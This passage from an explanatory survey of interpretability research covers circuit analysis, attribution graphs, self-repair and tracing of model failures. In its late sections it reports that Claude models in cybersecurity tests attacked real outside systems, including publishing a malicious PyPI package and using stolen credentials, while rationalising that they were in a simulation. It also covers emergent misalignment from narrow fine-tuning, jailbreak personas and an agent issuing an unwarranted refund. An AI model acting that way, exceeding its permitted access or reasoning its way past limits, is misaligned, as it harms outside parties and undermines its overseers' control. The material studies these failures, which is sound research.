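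An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the changed activation. Path patching sends the new value to only one chosen component, while the others still receive the old one. This shows whether one component influences another directly or through components in between, which researchers need to know to draw the connections in a circuit.

### A circuit for choosing between two names

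*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early circuit in a language model, which GPT-2 small uses to continue text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 examples, the model preferred the correct name to the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

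A person could solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found that the model does something similar. They started from the output, used path patching to find the attention heads that affect it directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on back towards the input. They ended up with 26 heads of seven kinds:

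| Kind of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attends to the first and passes on its position |
| Induction | Also signals the repetition, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition | Steers the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies the name to the output |
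| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the regular name movers are missing |

The researchers tested each role separately. The name movers, for example, gave "Mary" an average of 0.59 of their attention. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

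To measure how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference changed by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did at least as well, with a gap of 0.1. A high score doesn't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses, and several circuits may fit the same behaviour.

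To test whether the circuit was complete, the researchers removed the same heads from it and from the full model. If it was complete, both should get worse by about the same amount. They did when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole kind at once. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations, the gap between the two reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model evidently has other ways of doing the task. The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks, although the model couldn't do the task without those after the first layer.

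The circuit supports a prediction that a heatmap does not. A heatmap might show that "Mary" and both occurrences of "John" matter, but the circuit shows that the model relies on repetition, so a second "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra "John" in the same place lowered it to 0.4%. They admit that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, given enough effort.

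### How models compensate for missing parts

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They switched off all three name movers at once and expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to copy the name. Of the eight most influential, four resembled name movers even before the intervention. The other four behaved differently, and one of them seemed to copy the subject of the sentence instead.

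This compensation is called self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports self-repair in language models trained without dropout, where removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. It also describes late MLP blocks that lower the score of the most likely token. If they lower it less when the score has already fallen, they could also hide the effect of damage elsewhere in the model.

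*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair one attention head at a time. Over a million tokens of text in Pythia-1B, a small open model, it found self-repair in many heads, particularly in later layers. This occurred even in the last layer, after which only the final rescaling and the conversion to logits remain, so compensation by later layers can't be the whole explanation.

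Self-repair makes important components look less important than they are. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the rest of the network compensates for about 70% of a lost effect. If a head normally adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", removing it would lower the logit by only 0.6. The head would still show up in the results, but someone who took 0.6 as its contribution would underestimate it by more than a factor of three.

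### How an attribution graph works

The name circuit took a research team a great deal of manual work to find, and it explains one kind of sentence. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that aims to produce a diagram for any prompt, and the Dallas example comes from this method. The paper calls the diagram an attribution graph. Most of its nodes stand for single features, unlike those in the graphs that Tan and colleagues later drew.

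The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in a model, whereas a transcoder imitates a computation: it reads an MLP block's input and predicts the block's output from a few active features. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted output of that layer's MLP block and all later ones:

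ŷₗ = Σₖ≤ₗ aₖ Wₖ→ₗ

Here aₖ lists the strengths of the features that read from layer k, Wₖ→ₗ contains what each of them writes at layer l, and ŷₗ is the predicted output of the MLP block at layer l. As with a sparse autoencoder, training minimises prediction error plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token.

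Ameisen and colleagues substitute the transcoder for the original model's MLP blocks and call the result a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. In a test with an 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the prompts, although the researchers had left out the easiest predictions.

For each prompt they want to explain, they therefore make two corrections. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to predict. They also copy the attention weights and rescaling factors from the real run and hold them fixed. The stand-in's output on that prompt now matches the model's exactly, by construction. Every direct influence of one feature on another is also a simple product:

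edge from s to t = aₛ × wₛ→ₜ

For example, suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin", and a "say a capital" feature has a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.4. Multiplying strength by weight gives contributions of 2 and 1.2. If an error node adds another 0.3, "say Austin" receives 3.5. This is still attribution, but between neighbouring steps instead of from the prompt to the answer. Each step is a weighted sum, so there is no need to choose a baseline or deal with the other complications of attributing a whole network's output.

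The other nodes are the prompt's tokens and the candidate outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output through any path. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. People then group similar features by hand into units such as "Texas", and test the resulting explanation by suppressing or activating those groups in the original model.

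The method can also explain some arithmetic that heatmaps don't. For "36+59=", Haiku's graph has separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. On the last-digit path, a feature for "6 plus 9" promotes answers that end in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98, which is still about the right size but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. The pattern isn't perfect, because suppressing the 9 in the same way gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

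### Where attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas result is good evidence that a two-step computation occurs in Haiku, but it doesn't show how often the model answers questions that way.

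Error nodes are one reason for the failures. They have no inputs and no label, so a path that reaches one stops there. In one test, someone asked Haiku for malware in a sentence with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual prompts like this one, which are often the ones people want explained.

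Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph also can't explain why an attention head moved information between tokens, only what information it moved. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to features on the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Another method from 2025 attributes attention to pairs of features, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) notes that it doesn't usually produce simple circuits, because the computation is spread across many heads.

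The graph also includes only active features, but a behaviour may occur because a feature was inactive, as in a hallucination that Lindsey and colleagues studied.

The stand-in may also reach the right output by a different route from the model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew over the following layers. Their checks on individual graphs are also less independent than they look. The researchers usually pick the layer that gives the largest effect, and they hold activations at chosen values up to that layer, which guarantees some of the predicted effects before it. Changes in the model's answer, such as the switch to "Sacramento", are more convincing because the method doesn't guarantee them.

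Finally, each graph explains one output token, and the examples use short prompts. When the method works, a trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph in broad terms. At that rate, studying a separate graph for every token of a 500-token answer would take 500 to 1,000 hours.

### Query circuits

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) also explain a model's answer to one prompt, but they look for the circuit in the model itself. They therefore don't have to train a transcoder or risk using a stand-in that works differently from the model. The nodes are the model's attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge connects the output of one to the input of a later one. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the main model they tested, has 386,713 edges.

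They score an edge by the effect of replacing what it carries with the value from a corrupted version of the question. Testing every edge separately would be slow, so they estimate all the effects together with Integrated Gradients. They keep the edges with the highest scores and feed the rest corrupted values. To measure how well the circuit does, they use

faithfulness = 1 − min( |L model − L circuit| / |L model − L corrupted| , 1 )

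For multiple-choice questions, L is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the others. If L is 0.9 for the model, 0.1 for the model on the corrupted question and 0.58 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 1 − 0.32/0.8 = 0.6.

Edge scores computed from a single question were too noisy to give a small, faithful circuit. Wu and Barez therefore had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases, built a circuit from each version, and kept the one that did best on the original question. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, reached an average faithfulness of about 0.6. Without the paraphrases, reaching that level took about 200,000 edges.

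A circuit picked as the best of ten might get the right result by luck. To check this, Wu and Barez compared the 500-edge circuits for a randomly chosen sentence from the name task. All of them shared 66 edges, which suggests a common core but also a lot of variation.

Query circuits lack labels for what their components represent. For the Dallas prompt, one might show that an MLP block sends information to an attention head, but not that this information represents "Texas". Researchers can apply sparse autoencoders afterwards to identify the features involved. Wu and Barez did this for 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a gender bias, then switched off the gender-related features in each circuit. The gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she", initially 0.542 on average, fell by an average of 0.063 with the most faithful circuits and 0.011 with the least faithful. Faithfulness was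 therefore a useful guide to which features mattered, but most of the bias remained. A circuit with 5,000 edges is also far too large for anyone to read in full.

### Models built to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead of the method of analysis. In their weight-sparse transformers, nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, keeping fewer as training proceeds. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

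Researchers trained sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that did the task well while everything outside it was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

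Some circuits are small enough to describe completely. One, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, predicts whether a string should close with a single or double quotation mark. In the first MLP block, one neuron fires on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

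Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head tests whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 on each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes two. The same two brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, so the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this error on long nested lists and confirmed it. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

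Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to produce a frontier model. They had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one by one, which was not true of the dense models it examined.

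A weight-sparse model also doesn't directly explain the models people already use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a dense model with only four layers.

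## Can a failure be traced to a path inside the model?

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong birthplace for a minor politician. It may have learned a false birthplace in training. It may have learned the politician's name but not the birthplace, and guessed. Or it may have learned the right birthplace but followed an outdated document in the prompt. The wrong answer looks the same in all three cases, and a heatmap might highlight the politician's name every time. But the first case calls for better training data, the second for a model that more readily declines to answer when it lacks the information, and the third for a change in how much the model relies on its prompt.

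A failure pathway is the chain of internal steps by which a model arrives at a wrong answer or unwanted action. The main reason to explain failures in their own right is that knowing this pathway should tell a developer what to repair. Circuit researchers have mostly studied how models succeed. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 70 works on problems such as invented facts, harmful answers, bias and leaks of private data. It found that most circuit studies dealt with simple grammar or arithmetic and very few with real safety problems. Tan and colleagues did trace real benchmark errors, but only one token at a time.

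### False answers about people

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced one kind of failure to a pathway inside Claude. Claude declines by default to answer questions about people it doesn't recognise. VentureBeat reported that a question about a familiar subject activates features that inhibit this default, which allows Claude to answer. The mechanism misfires when Claude recognises a name but lacks the facts needed to answer, because the refusal still switches off and Claude makes something up.

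Some invented strengths show how one mechanism can produce both good and bad results:

| Person in the question | Default refusal | Inhibition by a familiar name | Refusal left | Relevant facts stored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up person | 5 | 0 | 5 | No | Declines |
| Famous athlete | 5 | 5 | 0 | Yes | Correct answer |
| Half-known researcher | 5 | 4 | 1 | No | Invented answer |

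A model that recognises a name has usually also learned facts about the person, so the mechanism mostly works. It fails when a name appeared often in the training data but the model learned little else about the person. VentureBeat suggests this could explain why models give confident false answers about well-known figures but refuse to answer questions about obscure ones.

The researchers tested the mechanism with Michael Batkin, a person they had made up. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude at first declined to answer a question about him, but invented details when the researchers injected signals of familiarity into the network. The question hadn't changed, so the injected signals must have caused the false answer.

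In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) had already found something similar with sparse autoencoders. Some directions in the activations indicated that a model could recall facts about an entity, such as an athlete or a film, and others indicated that it couldn't. Steering with these directions could make the model refuse questions about known entities, or invent facts about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused.

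Two groups found much the same mechanism and confirmed it by intervening, which is more support than most failure pathways have. Their experiments show that familiarity can cause a false answer, but they don't measure what share of false answers arise this way. A model that learned the wrong birthplace from its training data would also state it confidently. Making the refusal harder to switch off wouldn't correct that error, and it could make the model refuse questions it now answers correctly.

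### A stored fact against the prompt

A model can also have the right information and still not use it. One winning entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger language models do worse, began "Redefine pi as 500" and then asked for the first digit of pi. The right answer is 5, but GPT-3.5 got it wrong when researchers tried it in November 2023.

In their 2026 talk *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, Jin and Harrasse explain such errors as a competition between a mechanism that recalls what the model learned in training and one that uses the new definition in the prompt. Jin's group tracked the competition with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an earlier layer into vocabulary scores the same way the model does at its final layer. This shows which word scores highest at that point. They also compared what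 the attention heads and the MLP blocks contributed to each candidate word.

They found that larger models had a stronger memorisation circuit, which would explain why larger models can do worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model's recall adds 3 to the logit of "3" and the redefinition adds 4 to the logit of "5", so the model answers correctly. In a larger model, recall might add 7 and the redefinition 5, so the model wrongly answers "3" even though it processes the redefinition better than the small one.

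A developer who saw only the output might conclude that the model couldn't understand redefinitions and train it on more of them. If the logits above were real, weakening recall would work just as well. But neither mechanism should always determine the answer. A system that answers from retrieved documents should follow the documents, whereas a chatbot should correct a user who states something false. Jin and Harrasse give both examples, which imply that a good repair has to change the conditions under which each mechanism determines the answer, instead of permanently strengthening one of them.

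The same conflict occurs with images. In one example, a model has to complete a sentence about the logo on Mark Zuckerberg's shirt. Its stored knowledge supports "Facebook", but the picture shows an Amazon logo. Jin's group identified 20 attention heads that supported the answer from stored knowledge and 20 that supported the answer from the picture, and intervened on them while the model ran. They also used the second set to find which parts of the image mattered, then masked those parts.

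The group also studied recall and reasoning more broadly. They computed a direction as the difference between a model's average activations on factual questions and on problems that require reasoning, such as school arithmetic. Adding or removing this direction changed how strongly the model reasoned. However, in their talk they list counterfactual information among the open questions, so it isn't clear whether this direction also governs cases like the redefinition of pi.

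### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is a different kind of failure because it affects a model's general behaviour. It occurs when developers train a model further (fine-tune it) on a narrow task, such as writing code with security holes, and the model starts to behave harmfully in unrelated domains. To explain this, researchers have to account for both what the extra training changed and how the changed model produces a harmful answer.

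OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for the change with a sparse autoencoder. The researchers trained it on activations from the base version of GPT-4o, which had learned only to predict text. They then steered the original model with individual features to see which pushed it towards misaligned behaviour. They called the most effective one the "toxic persona" feature.

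In the pretraining text, this feature fires most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters. It also fires on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), most strongly on those that try to give the assistant a different character. The researchers concluded that the feature represents a simulated character with a consistent set of traits rather than a single trait. This would help explain why the misbehaviour spreads. If writing insecure code makes the model act like a malicious character, it may adopt that character's other habits too.

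In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the work to four models with public weights and compared their features before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

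They then steered with single features. In models that had not been misaligned, this produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. In misaligned models, it brought the rate almost back to its original level. The second result matters more for explaining the failure. A feature that can produce misaligned answers through steering might have nothing to do with how fine-tuning produces them. If suppressing the feature also restores a model that fine-tuning has misaligned, the feature is much more likely to be part of the actual pathway.

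Vetter and colleagues also asked where the features came from. They searched one million web documents from an open pretraining corpus and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. The full pathway would then start with stories in the pretraining data, which lead to a persona feature. Fine-tuning would strengthen this feature, and the feature would cause misbehaviour in many domains.

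There is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour, but weaker evidence that the stories affected the feature, because a document can match a feature without having created it. Lee and colleagues make the same point about methods that compare the internal representations of training examples and outputs. Influence functions, a more ambitious alternative, estimate how the model would change if one training example counted for less, but they rest on mathematical assumptions that rarely hold for large language models. The direct test would be to remove the villain stories, retrain the model from scratch and repeat the fine-tuning. This would be very expensive for a large model, and outsiders can't do it when a company keeps its training data secret.

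### A web agent that invents buttons

The feature explanations above concern models that answer questions. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that navigates live websites. On every page, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a list of available actions and told it to choose only from the list. They counted an action as hallucinated if it wasn't on the list. In 300 episodes, the agent took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them were hallucinated.

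For example, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. It tried to type into a search box that wasn't on its list, when it could have clicked the "Shop" link. The logit lens showed that the later layers of hallucinating runs settled on "Search", "Enter", "Find" or "Explore", common website labels that weren't on the page. The model often favoured the Chinese word for "search" at layer 24 before it switched to English. This suggests that such errors occur because the model settles on a general plan and then names the button that the plan would need.

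#### Prediction and steering

Aghzal and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream to tell hallucinated actions from valid ones. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.80. This means it would score a random hallucinated action higher than a random valid one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers kept each episode entirely in either the training or the test set, so the probe couldn't do well by remembering particular episodes.

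They take this as evidence that the hallucination is already determined before the model starts to write. A more cautious interpretation is that the probe may detect the kind of page, since some pages probably make hallucinations more likely, for instance because they have no search box. Jin and Harrasse warn that a probe can detect information the model doesn't use, and that activations have so many dimensions that a probe can often separate even random labels.

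Steering gives better evidence of causation. The researchers took the weights w of a probe trained at a later position, where the model starts to name the page element, and divided each weight by the standard deviation σ of the corresponding activation. They then scaled the result to length 1 and reversed its sign so that it pointed towards valid actions:

v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖

Adding this direction to the residual stream at layer 17 corrected 85% of the hallucinations and turned 7% of the valid actions into hallucinations. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of hallucinations would fall from 32.6% to about 9.6%. However, an action counts as corrected if it is on the list of valid actions, so it may still be a poor choice for the task.

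The correction also depended heavily on the prompt's format. When the researchers changed the original JSON list to a numbered list, the probes became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect, even though the probes had otherwise seen the same data. The direction therefore represented something about the format as well as the tendency to hallucinate.

#### Why the circuit was hard to find

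Steering changes the residual stream without showing which parts of the network caused a failure. Earlier work on models that answer from documents attributed hallucinations to MLP blocks that overpower the attention heads. To test this, Aghzal and colleagues amplified MLP blocks tenfold, one at a time, and added noise to individual attention heads. These changes produced hallucinations, but they were malformed text such as "VA R-1000000000…", whereas the model's natural errors were well-formed labels such as "Search make, model, or keyword".

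They then changed several components together, strengthening attention heads and halving the output of selected MLP blocks:

| Intervention | Hallucinations fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steering along the probe direction | 85% | 7% |
| All heads in layer 22, MLP blocks 22 to 24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| All heads in layers 22 and 27, MLP blocks 22 to 24 | 5.9% | 27.6% |
| Ten heads with the largest measured effects, MLP blocks 13, 15 and 24 | 4.4% | 3.5% |

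The 8.9% was the best result from many combinations. Steering can do so much better because it can cancel the combined effect of many components. Suppose 40 components each add 0.1 to the model's tendency to hallucinate. Switching off three of them lowers the total from 4 to 3.7, while subtracting 4 along the right direction brings it to zero, without anyone needing to know which components contributed.

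Circuit methods assume that a few components and input positions at one step account for a behaviour, and do so consistently across examples. Aghzal and colleagues call this assumption localizability. In the circuit for choosing between two names, 26 attention heads were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour. The agent's hallucinations didn't depend on a comparably small set of components.

The relevant part of the input was also hard to identify. When the model wrote "Search", the researchers added noise to different parts of the prompt. Noise in the action list lowered the average probability of "Search" to 0.325, compared with 0.672 for noise in the task description. The list mattered, but it can contain many elements, and the experiment didn't show which property of the list led the model to write "Search". In the Eiffel Tower example, by contrast, a researcher can change the landmark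 and see the answer change from "Paris" to "Rome".

The source of the model's information changed from step to step. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element earlier in the episode. In those steps, noise in the current action list did not change its choice, because it could recover the element from its record of past actions. A circuit that starts at the action list would therefore describe only some of the correct choices.

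The other assumption, stationarity, is that conditions stay comparable from step to step, so a researcher can use a fixed clean run as a baseline. But every action changes the page and adds to the agent's history. A valid and a hallucinated action may also come from different websites and tasks, so there is no reason to expect an activation from one run to mean the same thing in the other.

Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matched pairs by deleting the valid action the agent had chosen and running the model again. Only 38% of these changes produced a hallucination. At the next step, the two runs chose the same action only 28.1% of the time, and the word overlap between their pages was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same words. Patching activations between such runs would mix the effect of the hallucination with the effects of everything else that had changed.

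A ready-made sparse autoencoder didn't solve the problem either. The features that best separated hallucinated from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. The researchers suspect that autoencoders trained on ordinary text lack features for what an agent does, such as keeping track of a goal. Their study covers one fairly small model and one type of error, and better tools might reveal a clearer pathway. But web agents are a common application, and this error was easy to define and occurred hundreds of times, while many dangerous failures are much rarer.

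### Internal evidence about attacks on real systems

Anthropic had to explain a handful of rare failures in 2026, after several Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice machine to retrieve a secret. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to access a security company's database.

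Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the company took this to be what the model believed. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic conceded that the model's statements had been too weak a basis for such a firm conclusion. By then it had found a fourth incident, and it now attributed the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness.

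Clearer information may be enough to fix the failure if the model simply mistook the internet for a simulation, but its training needs to change if it was looking for reasons to continue with its task.

#### What changing the transcripts revealed

Most of the evidence about causes came from editing the transcripts and running the models again. Investigators added signs that the internet was real to the transcript, shortly before the point where Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI attack. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

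Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the attack was allowed. In reruns of this incident, the model interacted with the company's system about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was an established business barely changed this, reducing it to about 67%. A notice on the system that access wasn't permitted reduced it to 23%, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero.

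An internal research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of reruns. When investigators inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real, it stopped every time. All three models attacked outside systems, but different facts affected each one's behaviour. A warning about authorisation would address Opus 4.7's assumption, whereas the research model mainly needed to recognise that its targets were real.

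These experiments use the same logic as activation patching, but they change text instead of activations. They show which information affects a model's decision but not how the network processes it.

#### What the activations added

Anthropic examined the models' activations with two tools. A natural language autoencoder describes activations in sentences, and the T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. Mythos 5 had explicitly called its environment simulated in connection with 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text contained no such doubt. The T-lens showed signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text.

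The investigators also asked Mythos 5 whether it was doing harm. For 103 of 2,430 answers that described its actions as harmless (about 4%), the autoencoder produced descriptions of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing", in at least three of five attempts. But the model was writing an argument for why it could continue, so the autoencoder may only have been describing the text.

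For the research model, the same kind of signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack a real target but carried on with its task. The signal didn't appear reliably in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This difference makes the signal somewhat more credible, though ten cases are very few. The analysis found no sign that the model secretly thought its environment was real while calling it a simulation.

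Anthropic considers the internal evidence on Mythos 5 weakly suggestive and inconclusive on its own, because the autoencoder's descriptions can contain fabricated details and single-word scores are hard to interpret. That seems right, since even if the word "real" in a description reflects something in the network, the model may have represented the possibility without believing it. The measurements also don't establish a pathway, because they don't show that any hidden doubt affected what the model did next.

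Behavioural evidence supports the suspicion of bias more strongly. When investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1%. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about the long transcript changed how it interpreted the results. The internal analysis didn't identify what that was.

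### Repairs without explanations

Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for a root cause and didn't find one. Milder forms of biased reasoning occurred in a few per cent of training episodes, but they didn't become more common as training went on, so training didn't seem to reward them consistently. Anthropic did find that biased reasoning decreased with more training on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward a model for giving up. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, a version with more of this training averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the final model.

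For a developer who needs a safer model, such a repair may be more valuable than a circuit diagram. Aghzal and colleagues also predicted and corrected hallucinations but could not explain how the model produced them. But developers don't know when such a repair will stop working. In the web agent, a new list format weakened it. Anthropic's tests before release had missed the behaviour of Mythos 5. In a simulation of the incident, its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

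An explanation should let researchers predict where a model will fail. The mechanism for known names does this to some extent. It implies that a model will invent the most about people whose names are familiar but about whom it has learned little else. Researchers can test this on new names without looking inside the model.

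## What needs explaining when a model reasons at length or acts over many steps?

Many language models now write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens of reasoning, before they answer. An agent also calls tools and uses the results to choose its next action. In both cases, the model's own text becomes part of its input, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

The base-16 number 66666 has 19 binary digits. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which would make 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. Suppose a model is asked how many binary digits the number has, writes "5 × 4 = 20", and answers "20" several hundred tokens later. A heatmap for the final token would probably highlight the earlier "20". That would be accurate, but the mistake happened when the model failed to check for a leading zero.

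When a model reasons at length or acts over many steps, it is better to explain the trajectory, which is the full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in one run, or the point in it where the outcome became likely. The outcome also depends on chance. The system draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to the answer 19 in one run and 20 in the next.

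### Diagnosing failed agent runs

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compared explanations of ordinary classifiers with explanations of agents. For the classifiers, they trained two small models to pick out IT jobs from a collection of job advertisements, then made small changes to the data and checked whether attribution still ranked the words in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for a classifier that adds up weighted word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network.

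An agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks from the TAU-bench benchmark, using software tools to search, change and cancel bookings. Another agent, running on GPT-4.1, attempted 33 tasks from AssistantBench that involved gathering information on the web. GPT-5 then read the record of each run, without being told the outcome, and checked it for six kinds of fault. These included choosing an unsuitable tool, abandoning the plan and losing track of the current situation, such as which booking the agent had already changed.

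Losing track was the clearest sign of failure in the airline tasks. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of runs:

| | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent lost track of the situation | 10 | 6 |
| Agent kept track | 9 | 25 |

The fault therefore occurred in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of the runs with the fault and 73.5% of those without it. Elsewhere the paper counts 22 failures and 28 successes, so the exact numbers are uncertain. In AssistantBench, GPT-5 found a poor choice of tool in 48% of the failed runs and in none of the successful ones, but only two runs succeeded.

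A list of faults shows a developer where to look in a particular run. It doesn't establish that a fault caused the failure, since a difficult task could make an agent both lose track and fail. Incorrect tool calls, one of the listed faults, were more common in successful airline runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%). Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are mainly correlational.

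They also concluded that attribution can't reliably diagnose failures in agent runs, but their experiment doesn't test this directly. They reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no labels from GPT-5, trained a second model to predict success from those labels, and applied SHAP to that model, rather than attributing an agent's actions to the text it had read. The scores showed which faults tended to accompany failure across all 50 runs, but not where any single run went wrong, because the labels didn't contain that information. The stable rankings came from a word-counting classifier, which is among the easiest kinds of model to explain.

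### Attribution over a trajectory

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies attribution to the agent's history itself. In its example, a customer asks about a late parcel and the agent immediately issues a refund. There is no error message, but the company would want to know why the agent gave away money. The agent's memory contains earlier refunds that earned high ratings.

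Their method splits the run into components C₁, C₂ and so on, such as a user's message, a retrieved memory, a tool's output or a passage of reasoning. It shows these to the model one at a time and records how the probability of the agent's actual action, a, changes:

gain of Cᵢ = log P(a | C₁ … Cᵢ) − log P(a | C₁ … Cᵢ₋₁)

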